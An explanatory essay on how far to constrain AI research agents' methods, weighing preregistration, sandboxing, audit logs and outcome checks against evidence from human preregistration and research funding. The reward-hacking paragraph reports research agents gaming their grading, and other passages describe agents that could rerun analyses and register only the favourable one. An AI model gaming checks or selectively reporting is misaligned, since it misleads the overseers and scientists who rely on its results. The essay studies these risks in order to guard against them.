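# Constraining the methods of AI research agents or leaving them free

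## What it means to constrain a research agent's methods

A research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of a research project by itself, such as forming hypotheses, running experiments and writing up the results. Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and may prescribe its steps. Whoever deploys such an agent has to decide how much to constrain its methods. They can make it follow procedures that other people can inspect, or let it choose its own methods and judge it by its results.

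*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the field back to Adam, a robotic system of the 2000s that proposed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between those hypotheses, and ran the experiments itself. Adam worked within a narrow, logically defined space and logged its hypotheses in machine-readable form. Newer agents are far less constrained. The definition in *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) requires that the system, not a human, select the next action in at least one stage of the research. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) grades autonomy from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where an AI system could complete research without them. It places even the most integrated systems at L2, where the agent executes and people verify.

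A research agent makes choices about method throughout a project. Suppose an education ministry gives an agent attendance records from 400 schools and asks whether starting the school day later improves attendance. The agent reads earlier studies and guesses that it does, because a later start lets teenagers sleep more. It writes code to clean the data, drops 30 schools with patchy records, compares schools that start early with schools that start late, and finds no difference. It then looks only at pupils over fourteen, adjusts for family income, and finds that pupils at late-starting schools miss two fewer days a year, which it reports as its main finding.

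The agent decided on its own to drop the 30 schools and to single out the older pupils. Both choices are defensible, and a human analyst might have made them too. But someone who reads only the final comparison cannot tell whether the agent tested one idea or tried a dozen and kept the one that worked.

### Route, means, record and product

A constraint on methods fixes what the agent does and in what order. The ministry could demand preregistration, which would have the agent record its hypothesis and analysis plan before it sees any results. Software can enforce this. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system that freezes a preregistration before letting it govern a run, and that has one component produce the evidence and another judge it. Such rules can be painful to follow. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a project on provincial funding guidelines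 whose team ran its preregistered test on years of data it had never read. The test met the plan's no-go condition, and the team withdrew its claim instead of reinterpreting it.

Rules on the means limit the actions the agent can take. The ministry might cut off web access so that the agent cannot look up published results for the same schools, or let it read the attendance records but not change them. Similarly, a laboratory might give the agent a fixed list of permitted operations.

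A rule on the record lets the agent drop schools and try subgroups as long as it leaves a trace, which is the stored record of its reasoning, code, tool calls and intermediate results. Requiring legible reasoning, which a human or another model can follow and check, is also a rule on the record. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes that research tools log every agent action automatically, so that researchers don't have to report them. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that someone else would need to reproduce a run. A good record also helps enforce rules on the means. Scientists working with *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used audit agents, which are AI systems that read another agent's record, to detect forbidden downloads and keep test data from leaking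 into the work.

Finally, the ministry can check the product. It could withhold the data for 100 schools from the agent and test whether the two-day difference appears there too. This held-out test is one kind of outcome check. Others include replicating a study and verifying a proof with a computer program. Rules on the route, the means and the record are method constraints, but an outcome check is not, because it leaves the agent free to choose its methods.

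Developers tend to want several of these together. *AutoScientists* (2026) tested a team of agents only on public computational benchmarks, and lists requirements for using the agents elsewhere: sandboxed code execution (running programs in a sealed-off environment) with audit logs, human approval for sensitive actions, hidden test sets and independent replication.

### Valid findings and safe conduct

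One reason to constrain an agent is to make its findings valid. An agent that tries many analyses will eventually find an impressive result by luck, and King warns that repeatedly inspecting results, changing endpoints or stopping when the desired answer appears can invalidate conventional statistical tests. King still accepts that agents may adapt their experiments, but says they should record every adaptation and use statistics suited to adaptive designs.

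The other reason to constrain an agent's methods is to keep its actions safe and open to human correction. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) argues that as agents become more capable and gain more tools, people lose some of their practical ability to monitor, understand and correct them. In King's view, a system that reaches a correct result by violating legal, ethical or safety constraints has failed as a scientist.

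A rule can improve the quality of an agent's findings without making the agent safer, or the reverse. A preregistered plan would not stop the agent in the school project from sending pupils' names to an outside server, and a sandbox would not stop it from reporting whichever subgroup gave the best result by chance. Cutting off web access helps with both. So if a rule was there for safety, evidence that it leaves the quality of findings unchanged does not settle whether to keep it.

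King thinks that a safety rule requiring human approval for every action may slow science without making it more reliable. He suggests that a laboratory might let an AI system pick routine experiments while people approve hazardous or irreversible ones.

### Free discovery, strict testing

Philosophers of science have long separated how someone comes by an idea from what makes the idea credible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Bacon and Newton meant their methods both to generate knowledge and to secure it. In 1840 William Whewell separated the "happy thought" that begins a discovery, for which he believed no rules could exist, from the work of developing and verifying it. The terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" became associated with Hans Reichenbach in the 1930s, and Karl Popper held that logic applies only to the second,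 the testing of ideas. A scientist can develop a theory and assess its support in the same week, so the distinction is not usually one of time.

If the merit of an idea does not depend on where it came from, there is little reason to regulate how an agent gets its ideas, as long as they are tested strictly. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies this reasoning to neural networks, which are opaque in that nobody can state the rule by which they turn inputs into outputs. In one of Duede's cases, from mathematics, researchers suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from the geometric ones, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then looked at which inputs mattered most and used them to frame a conjecture. A proof of such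 a conjecture does not rely on the network, so the network's opacity does no harm.

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) disputes that testing afterwards is the main safeguard. It argues that discovery and justification are often intertwined. The developers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, for example, had theoretical grounds to expect reliable predictions before anyone had validated them on a large scale. The paper also notes that a single AI-generated weather forecast can be physically incoherent in ways that are hard to screen for, so forecasters generate hundreds at a time and validate the whole set against held-out data. Part of the reliability therefore comes from how people arrange the work. This objection doesn't apply to the knot case, because a proof settles the matter completely, but few fields have a final test that good.

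Statisticians draw a related distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) defines exploratory research as looking for patterns and generating hypotheses, and confirmatory research as testing hypotheses fixed in advance, often on new data. Exploration should be sensitive enough to find whatever might work, and confirmation specific enough to weed out false positives. The paper places the two on a continuum and allows that one study may contain both. The result about older pupils is exploratory. Testing it on the 100 schools that the agent never saw could confirm it, but testing it again on the original schools could not, because the same data cannot both generate and test a hypothesis (Dirnagl, 2020, *Preregistration of exploratory research*).

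In *We Need Both Exploratory and Confirmatory* (1980), the statistician John Tukey defended the need for both kinds of analysis. The abstract on CAUSEweb, a site for statistics teachers, describes confirmatory analysis as easier to computerize, which seems a little dated now that agents do so much exploratory work.

Not everyone accepts the division between exploratory and confirmatory analysis. The blog post *exploratory data analysis and confirmatory data analysis are the same thing* (2025) argues that graphs and significance tests are both ways of checking a model. *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* points out that researchers often equate "confirmatory" with "planned", although the two can differ. This difference matters for agents because they can produce a detailed plan for a worthless test in seconds.

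Dirnagl also proposes a compromise in which exploratory researchers register a question and some tentative rules, then log each decision as they make it, so that flexibility is "maintained but disclosed". The constraint then applies to what researchers record rather than which methods they use. Dirnagl concedes that researchers could log selectively. Selective logging is harder for an agent, provided that the scaffold writes the log and the agent cannot edit it.

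### A simple model of the choice

Some arithmetic helps to show what the choice depends on. Let the expected value of one run of an agent be

V = pB − f(1 − d)L − c

Here p is the chance that the run yields a true finding, and B is the value of that finding. The chance of a false finding is f, and checking catches a share d of false findings, so the chance that people accept a false one is f(1 − d). L is the loss from each false finding they accept, and c is the cost of checking.

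The numbers below are invented, with B and L both set at 100.

| Agent | p | f | d | c | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1 | 8 |
| Free | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 3 | 7 |
| Free, with better checking | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 3 | 13 |

The constrained agent gains 10 points from true findings, loses 1 to false findings that its checks miss and loses 1 to checking, for a net score of 8. The free agent finds twice as many truths and gains 20, but it makes four times as many errors, and its checks miss half of them. It loses 10 to those missed errors and 3 to checking, for a net score of 7. If its checks caught 80% of errors, it would lose only 4 to missed errors and score 13. The two agents score the same when the free agent's checks catch 55% of its errors.

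The constrained agent leads in the first comparison only because its errors are easier to catch. If people caught only half of them, as with the free agent's, its value would drop to 6.5, below the free agent's 7. Rules on the record are meant to make errors easy to catch. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) similarly defines an agent as auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them.

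Even when 80% of errors are caught on both sides, the constrained agent comes out ahead again once the harm from a false finding exceeds about 2.7 times the value of a true one. A wrong drug target that leads to a failed trial might well do that much harm, while a wrong guess about which software setting runs faster probably would not.

*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) uses nearly the same formula for a reader who can ignore a paper, trust it or check it. It treats every paper as either right or wrong, so f equals 1 − p. In the notation used here, checking is worthwhile when fdL exceeds c, which holds comfortably in all three rows of the table. But readers have a fixed amount of attention, so as AI makes papers easier to write, checking each one becomes harder to justify. The share of papers that anyone verifies falls to zero as the effort of writing does. The trend reverses if AI reduces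 the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing.

Checking AI outputs already appears to be a burden. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites a survey in which 46% of scientists who save time by using AI reported spending more than a quarter of the saved time checking its outputs. Automating the checks could reduce this burden, but *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) reports that automated tools still miss far too many of the significant errors in manuscripts to serve as a filter.

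How high d can go depends heavily on the field. Ding and colleagues rank checks in eight tiers. Programs that verify formal proofs are at the top, followed by executable tests, then physical experiments and simulators. Human expert judgment is sixth, and a model's opinion of its own work is last. *AutoResearch AI* likewise finds high autonomy most credible where people can run and verify the results quickly.

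An agent may learn to pass even a good automatic check without doing what the check was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic, an AI company, considers automated research already practical on problems whose outcomes can be graded, but its agents gamed the grading in ways its researchers had not anticipated. A value of d estimated from honest mistakes may therefore be too high for an agent that is trying to pass the check.

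The formula leaves out true findings that a strict check wrongly rejects. It also treats runs as independent, although Kuhle points out that papers written with the same AI share its errors, so a hundred that agree may be no stronger evidence than one. Its most serious omission is harm done during the work. If the agent in the school project leaks the pupils' records, or an agent in a laboratory mixes something explosive, the damage is the same whether the finding is true or false. One could subtract a term for this harm, but changing d would not reduce it, because an outcome check begins only after the agent has finished. Reducing the harm requires limiting the agent's tools or having someone watch who can stop the run.

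## Preregistration in human science

Human researchers had the problem of the school study long before AI agents did. They call it p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one reaches statistical significance and then reporting that one. By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as striking less than 5% of the time (a threshold written as α = 0.05).

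Suppose that a later start has no effect at all, and that the analyst tests ten year groups separately. Each test has a chance α of giving a false positive and a chance 1 − α of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all k of them find nothing is (1 − α)^k, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − α)^k

With ten tests this comes to 40%, and with a hundred it is over 99%.

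Different year groups contain different pupils, so those ten tests are close to independent. Most real analyses overlap much more. A test on pupils over thirteen uses nearly the same children as a test on pupils over fourteen, and adjusting for family income doesn't change who is in the data. If luck produces a false positive in one such test, it will probably produce one in the other too, and this correlation lowers the overall risk. If the ten tests amounted to five identical pairs, the analyst would have only five independent chances of a false positive, and the risk would be 23%. But the risk can never fall below the 5% of a single test.

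A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. Ten tests at 0.5% each carry a total risk of a false positive of at most 5%, however correlated they are. But readers rarely know how many tests there were, and the analyst may not know either. An analyst who sees in the data that older pupils look promising and tests only them has run one test, but would have run a different one if the younger pupils had looked promising. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists some of the choices involved, such as which data to exclude, when to stop collecting it and how to define the outcome. It also cites survey evidence that exploiting these choices was a routine part of scientific work.

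The harm from testing each hypothesis in several ways depends on how many of the hypotheses are true. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and that one planned test detects a true effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. They get 8 true positives and 4 or 5 false ones, so a little over a third of their positive findings are wrong. If they instead run ten independent tests of each hypothesis and accept any positive result, they get about 36 false positives. Even if they also detect all 10 true effects, nearly four in five of their positive findings are wrong.

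The published record is better than that, but not by much. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports repeated tests of 274 positive claims from papers published from 2009 to 2018, and 55% of the claims had a significant result in the original direction. Most of the replications were large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time. P-hacking is only one possible reason for the failures, since effects can also differ between places and decades.

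### What each kind of commitment fixes

The logician Charles Peirce wrote in 1878 that a scientist should state the hypothesis as a question before making the observations that test it. In 1997, a United States law began to require registration of certain clinical trials, and the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Psychologists adopted preregistration in the 2010s. It now has three main forms, which bind researchers to very different degrees.

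In the simplest form of preregistration, researchers write down what they intend to study and upload it to a public registry, which dates it. They then collect the data, and their paper cites the registration so that readers can compare the two. Registration commits researchers only to what the entry states, which may be very little. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) describes the required fields of the American Economic Association's registry as skeletal. Some economists register an outcome as vague as "health outcomes", which leaves them free to choose among dozens of measures later.

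A pre-analysis plan closes most of those gaps. It specifies the exact outcome variables, the steps for cleaning the data and the statistical model. For the school study, it might define attendance as days missed per pupil per year, drop any school with more than a tenth of its records missing, and name the one age group to examine separately. About half of the researchers who preregister with the economists' registry attach such a plan, though nobody reviews it. Psychologists generally count the plan as part of preregistration, so the word means a much stronger commitment in psychology than in economics. A plan doesn't oblige a journal in either field to publish a disappointing result.

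A Registered Report adds that obligation. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes the process. Authors first send a journal their question, theory, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, without results. Reviewers criticize the design while the authors can still change it. If the journal approves, it grants "in principle acceptance", a promise to publish whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the protocol and interpret the results sensibly. The authors usually register the approved protocol, then run the study and submit the full paper. Reviewers check whether the authors followed the protocol and whether the evidence supports the conclusions, but they may not dispute the methods again.

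The authors can still add unplanned analyses at the second stage, provided they label them as such. They can make only minor changes to the protocol, and only with the editor's approval, according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), a guide for neuropsychologists. The journal can also agree in advance on quality checks, such as whether a treatment reached the patients, so that its promise does not force it to publish a botched study.

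### Fewer positive results

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials in heart medicine. The trials tested drugs or dietary supplements and were funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered in advance.

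Registration reached every trial at about the same time, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from those of other changes around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for new treatments to help. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could dismiss some rival explanations. For example, about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later treatments were not tested against stronger comparison treatments. But they say that their design does not allow a causal conclusion.

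A less famous number in the same paper is probably better evidence, because it doesn't depend on comparing decades. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, some cardiovascular outcome other than the main one showed a significant benefit. If those teams had been free to pick their main outcome after seeing the results, almost half of the trials might have reported success, which is not far from the old rate. However, some of those secondary benefits may have been real.

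In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis in the paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

The 96% is hard to believe on its own. Researchers often aim for a sample that would detect a true effect 80% of the time. Such studies should fail about a fifth of the time even if every hypothesis is true, as Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) point out for sports science in *The Uptake of Preregistration*. So either psychologists were choosing what to report, journals were choosing what to print, or both.

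It is less clear how much of the gap the format itself explains. Chambers and Tzavella note that authors with a guaranteed publication may test riskier hypotheses, and that the format may attract researchers who were already careful. Only about half of the hypotheses in Registered Reports came from original studies. The rest were presumably replications, and researchers often choose to replicate findings they doubt. The format also combines a fixed plan with a promise to publish, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributes.

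Brodeur and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of a pre-analysis plan. They gathered 15,992 test statistics from 314 randomized trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Authors had preregistered 83 of the trials, and 44 of those had a pre-analysis plan. The team then examined results close to the 5% significance threshold. Without p-hacking or selective publication, about as many results should narrowly miss significance as narrowly reach it, so a surplus of barely significant results is suspicious.

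Preregistration alone made no detectable difference. Among the preregistered trials, however, the share of borderline results that just cleared the threshold was about 10 percentage points lower in trials with a plan than in those without one. The team also estimated that significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones for trials with a plan, and 2.09 times as likely for preregistered trials without one.

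The same paper contains a reason for caution about this apparent benefit of detailed plans. The ratio for trials with no preregistration was 1.67, so the trials registered without a plan look worse than the ones that were never registered. Registration can hardly have made people p-hack more, and it seems likelier that the two groups of researchers differed to begin with. The difference in borderline results between trials with a plan and unregistered trials was also not significant. This part of the analysis was not preregistered, and the paper describes it as exploratory. The main definition of preregistration was also loose, because it counted any trial registered before it ended, and only 29 were registered before they began.

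Parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities, is a good place to test preregistration because, if psychic ability does not exist, every positive result is false and a well-run test at the 5% level should give a positive result about one time in twenty. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) compared experiments from a registry at the University of Edinburgh with unregistered ones in the same journals. The registered experiments supported 16 of 100 hypotheses (16%), and the unregistered ones supported 95 of 204 (47%).

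If there is nothing to find, registration therefore removed most of the false positives but left about three times as many as chance would produce. Registering a plan doesn't prevent flaws such as a badly shuffled deck of cards or a subject overhearing the answer. Some unfavorable results may also be missing, since 15 of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies had posted no results. Experiments were not randomly assigned to the registry, and Watt helped found it.

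Unlike ordinary registries, this registry has administrators who review each confirmatory plan, ask for changes to almost all of them, and do not let researchers withdraw a plan once testing has begun. Wiseman and Watt contrast it with an earlier comparison in psychology that looked only at studies on ordinary, unreviewed registries. In that comparison, about 68% of results were positive with or without preregistration. Together with the economics results, this suggests that preregistration works when the plan is detailed and someone else has read it critically.

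Fewer positive results do not prove that the studies are better. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports*, had 353 researchers judge 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers. Half of the ordinary papers shared a lead author with a Registered Report, and half were on a similar topic in the same journal. The judges scored the question and methods before reading the results. Registered Reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria. The differences were large for rigour but slight and uncertain for novelty, with no sign that the format makes research duller.

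Authors had chosen the format themselves, though, and matching on the lead author removes only some of that difference. Both lead authors of the study had worked at the Center for Open Science, which promotes Registered Reports. In the Center's announcement of the findings, *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), Errington warns that a randomized trial would support a firmer causal conclusion.

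### Departures from the plan

Preregistration doesn't constrain researchers if they can ignore their plan without anyone noticing. Bennett and colleagues examined 2,006 papers published in 19 sports science journals in 2024. Only 201 were preregistered, and 134 of those stated a hypothesis. For 93 of those 134, the registration either had no hypothesis or had a different one from the paper.

One would not expect preregistration to achieve much with so many changes, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that it didn't. Results fully supported the hypothesis in 45% of preregistered papers and 57% of the others, a difference they call negligible. That conclusion may be too harsh, because the hypothesis clearly failed in 28% of preregistered papers, nearly twice the 15% among the others. Many papers found partial support, which makes the comparison less clear.

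Other fields have the same problem. *A manifesto for reproducible science* (2017) cites a project in which 13% of clinical trials reported outcomes that fully matched their registrations. Most of the trials omitted registered outcomes and added new ones. Wiseman and Watt report that around a third of preregistered clinical trials change the main outcome. In the economics trials, about a third of the estimates in preregistered papers were for outcomes not in the registration, and eight papers reported none of their registered outcomes among their main results.

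Departing from a preregistered plan can be sensible. Bennett and colleagues had preregistered their own study, but merged two groups of journals when they found that the lowest-ranked journals published few papers. They also enlarged the sample and checked all of the data instead of a tenth. Their paper lists each change and gives the originally planned analysis in a supplement, so readers can judge whether the changes were convenient. Readers cannot do this when researchers change their hypothesis without mentioning it.

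One embarrassing departure from preregistration happened in a paper about preregistration. In November 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to the news report *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor* (2024), the paper claimed that preregistration, large samples and open methods had raised the replicability of 16 findings to 86%, compared with 30% to 70% in some earlier analyses. The head of the Center for Open Science was a co-author.

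The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. In its notice, the journal said that the paper had misstated what the study set out to test, that outcomes and analyses had been chosen with knowledge of the data, and that there was a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim", although the paper had said that these were preregistered. Bak-Coleman and Devezer, whose complaint led to the investigation, had found in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that replicability was not the project's original outcome of interest. The retracted paper's authors had planned to examine whether merely studying an effect scientifically changes it.

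The retraction removes one study that seemed to show that preregistration improves replicability, but it does not show that preregistration fails to do so. The case also shows how much work it takes to enforce a plan. The project's files were public, and two peer reviewers had asked before publication about missing details of the pilot studies, yet the paper still appeared. The later investigation took more than seven months. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica (2024), a blogger and computer scientist who served as a reviewer in the investigation, describes looking for the preregistrations that the paper claimed for its pilots and finding only a handful. She now doubts that practices like preregistration turn results into solid science. A commenter on her post made what seems a fairer point, that preregistration makes it harder to get impressive results from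 bad studies and so reduces the motive to run them.

### Whether a plan is worth its cost

Economists have been the most sceptical about the effort plans require. Brodeur and colleagues cite Benjamin Olken's 2015 discussion of the drawbacks of plans, where he points out that a typical economic trial has several hypotheses and many outcomes, which makes a plan hard to write. A thorough plan also has to cover what the analyst will do if many people drop out or a measure proves unreliable. Ten such yes-or-no contingencies allow 1,024 combinations. Researchers who cannot foresee them all can instead use blinded analysis, which Chambers and Tzavella recommend. The analyst makes the remaining decisions on data in which someone has disguised the results, for instance by scrambling which patients received the drug.

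The effort of preregistering may fall hardest on junior researchers, who have less time and fewer assistants. There is little sign of this so far with Registered Reports. Chambers and Tzavella found that doctoral students and postdocs were first authors on 77% of 141 submissions at four journals. At *Cortex*, one of the journals that launched the format, early-career researchers led 78% of Registered Reports and 67% of ordinary papers.

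In the same year as Olken, Lucas Coffman and Muriel Niederle argued that pre-analysis plans have limited upside, especially where replications are feasible. If another team can cheaply repeat a study, the repetition will expose a false positive no matter how the original analyst found it. This argument for checking outcomes instead of constraining methods is good for short laboratory experiments but much weaker for heart trials. Several of the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample took more than ten years from first funding to publication, and doctors would be prescribing on the basis of the first result while waiting for a replication.

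Plans can also be too rigid. Researchers learn things while running a study, and a better statistical method may appear before they finish, so holding them to the original plan would waste what they have learned. The usual reply is that preregistration allows unplanned analyses and only requires researchers to label them. Brodeur and colleagues mention a version of this from Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, in which researchers publish a short report that follows the plan exactly, alongside a full paper that may depart from it.

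That reply works if readers treat labelled exploration fairly. If journals and readers value only confirmed predictions, authors have a reason to disguise exploration as planned work or to avoid exploring. Brodeur and colleagues similarly warn that plans may no longer be linked to credible results if they become compulsory, because people who now write careful plans by choice would be joined by people who treat them as a formality.

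A more basic objection is that preregistration may not improve inference. *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi et al., 2020) argued that a statistical test is informative only if it follows closely from a theory. If the theory is too vague to imply a particular test, preregistering the test does not make the theory more precise. A researcher could preregister the prediction that pupils with longer surnames miss fewer school days, follow the plan perfectly and still learn nothing about attendance.

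Berna Devezer and colleagues objected on mathematical grounds in *The Case for Formal Methodology in Scientific Reform* (2021). They argued that researchers can validly use the same data more than once if their calculations account for how the data influenced the choice of test. If so, Dirnagl's rule that the same data cannot both generate and test a hypothesis is too strong. An analyst who picks the best of ten subgroups and corrects for that choice can draw a valid conclusion without preregistering anything. Economists are developing such methods, and *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) addresses valid inference for analyses that researchers did not preregister.

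Both objections seem right about what preregistration cannot do, but neither removes the practical case for it. Szollosi's point concerns whether a test was worth running, whereas preregistration helps readers interpret a test that has been run. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (2025) describes the benefit in terms of severity, which is how likely a test was to expose a false claim. A team that predicts an effect of a particular size takes a bigger risk of being wrong than one that predicts some difference somewhere, and a dated plan shows which prediction the team made. Devezer's correction requires an accurate account of every choice that depended on the data. Human analysts seldom keep one and may misremember their choices.

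### Costs that depend on human time

Much of the burden of preregistration is the time it takes people, but an agent can draft a detailed plan in seconds. That removes most of the difficulty Olken describes and the disadvantage junior researchers face. An agent could also write the plan as working code and try it on simulated data before touching the real data, as Chambers and Tzavella advise human authors to do. It could log every test it runs, providing the accurate account that Devezer's correction requires.

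Review is harder to speed up. The first stage of a Registered Report typically delays a project by several months, and in clinical research the authors may have to go back and forth between a journal and an ethics committee that each insist on approving the protocol. That delay is tolerable before a three-year study, but it would take up almost all of the project's time if an agent could finish the study itself in an afternoon. The Edinburgh registry has reviewed about a hundred plans since 2012, and a busy agent could produce that many in a day. Software such as *RegCheck* (2026), which compares registrations with the papers that follow, might take over some of the checking. But this comparison shows only whether researchers did what they announced, and reviewers of Registered Reports also judge whether the study is worth doing.

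Other drawbacks stay the same whether a person or an agent writes the plan. Many journals expect a Registered Report to have a large sample, and somebody has to recruit and pay the participants. A heart trial takes years because patients take years to fall ill. A plan that stops a researcher from acting on something learned halfway through does as much harm when the researcher is an agent as when it is a person.

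Preregistration may, however, offer weaker protection when an agent does the research. A plan for a heart trial is credible mainly because the data do not exist yet. Many agents work on existing data, and an agent could run a hundred analyses in minutes and then register the one that gave the result it wanted. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) concludes that traditional preregistration cannot safeguard analyses that a language model can rerun immediately. For the school study, the ministry would have to withhold the attendance records until the agent had filed its plan.

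## Freedom for human scientists: long grants and models of scientific search

Preregistration holds scientists to a plan, while some research funders do nearly the opposite. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American organization, picks biomedical scientists instead of projects, supports them for years at a time and lets them change direction when they like. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder in the same field, mostly pays for specific projects. Its grants typically last three to five years, and applicants describe what they expect to deliver.

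In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) used the contrast between Howard Hughes Medical Institute and NIH funding to estimate how freedom affects research. They followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s. The appointments ran for five years, and the institute was lenient at the first review. NIH reviewers were much less forgiving of failed projects.

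The economists compared the Howard Hughes scientists with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and worked mainly on NIH money. Ordinary NIH grantees would have been a poor match, because Howard Hughes chooses people who are already doing very well. The economists gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the Howard Hughes scientists, then compared how each group's output changed over time. Suppose an appointee goes from four papers a year to seven, while a similar prizewinner goes from four to five. The estimated effect is then two papers a year, because the appointee would probably have gained one anyway.

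The Howard Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than this comparison predicted, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues took this as a sign that the scientists were taking more risks, since people who were just better at research should have published fewer such papers.

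The rise in flops is weaker evidence of bolder research than it looks. If total output rose by 39% and flops by 35%, the share of papers that flopped hardly changed, while the share that became big hits rose by about two fifths. Bolder research could produce that pattern, but so could a well-funded laboratory that does more research and does some of it better. The keywords on the scientists' papers also shifted towards newer subjects, which is more persuasive evidence.

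The comparison can't separate the effect of freedom from that of money, since Howard Hughes also gave its scientists more money. It can't fully rule out selection either, because the institute's reviewers may have spotted promise that doesn't show up in a publication record. Prestige is a smaller concern. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang later found that a Howard Hughes appointment gave only a small and brief citation boost to papers the scientists had already published.

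It is also unclear which kind of freedom mattered. Howard Hughes scientists could choose their questions and drop projects that weren't working. But they still had to satisfy ethics committees and journal reviewers, and nobody measured whether they used looser methods within a study. The result is therefore much stronger evidence for letting scientists choose what to study than for letting them choose how to test it.

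### Why early failure has to be affordable

The theory behind the comparison comes from *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011), which models a worker who can use a familiar method, try a new one or do nothing. The employer sees the results but not the worker's choice.

A hypothetical scientist has two years of funding and can use either a familiar method or a new one each year. The familiar method has a 50% chance of succeeding in any year. The new method either always works or never works, with a 40% chance that it always works. A scientist who tries the new method in the first year keeps it if it succeeds and otherwise goes back to the familiar one.

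| Plan | Chance of success in year 1 | Chance of success in year 2 | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method in both years | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| New method first | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The 0.7 is the 40% chance that the new method works, plus half of the remaining 60%. Trying the new method is the better plan even though it is more likely to fail at first, because what the scientist learns is useful in the second year.

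It becomes more useful as the funding gets longer. Let p be the success rate of the familiar method, q the chance that the new one works, and T the number of years. Trying the new method first is worthwhile if

q > p / (T − (T − 1)p)

When p is 0.5 and the scientist has two years, q has to exceed one in three. The threshold falls to one in six with five years and one in eleven with ten. A longer grant therefore justifies trying riskier ideas.

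The scientist may still not want to try new methods. If the funder rewards success in the first year, the familiar method is the better choice, with a 50% chance of success against 40%. If the funder rewards success in the second year, the new method is better, at 70% against 50%. Cutting off funding after a bad first year further discourages trying the new method, because 0.3 of that plan's 1.1 expected successes come from going back to the familiar method after a failure, which a scientist who has lost the grant cannot do. A scientist who mainly wants to keep the laboratory open will avoid the risk.

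For the same reason, the best contract in Manso's model can pay more to someone who fails and then succeeds than to someone who succeeds and then fails. In the example, a scientist who uses the familiar method has a 25% chance of succeeding and then failing. One who tries the new method first never succeeds and then fails, so this sequence shows that the scientist used the familiar method. In some cases the employer should even pay a bonus for early failure. But such a bonus also appeals to people who do no work, so the employer has to combine it with a large reward for later success.

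Telling people that they may fail is not always enough. Manso describes a Bank of America team that tested new services in 25 branches and had a target failure rate of 30%, but only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that the rest of the bank would not accept them if they had too many failures.

The funder also has to commit in advance. After a failed first year it may look sensible to stop paying, and a scientist who expects this will choose safe projects from the start. In Manso's model, a series of short contracts makes exploration more expensive, and sometimes impossible, to encourage.

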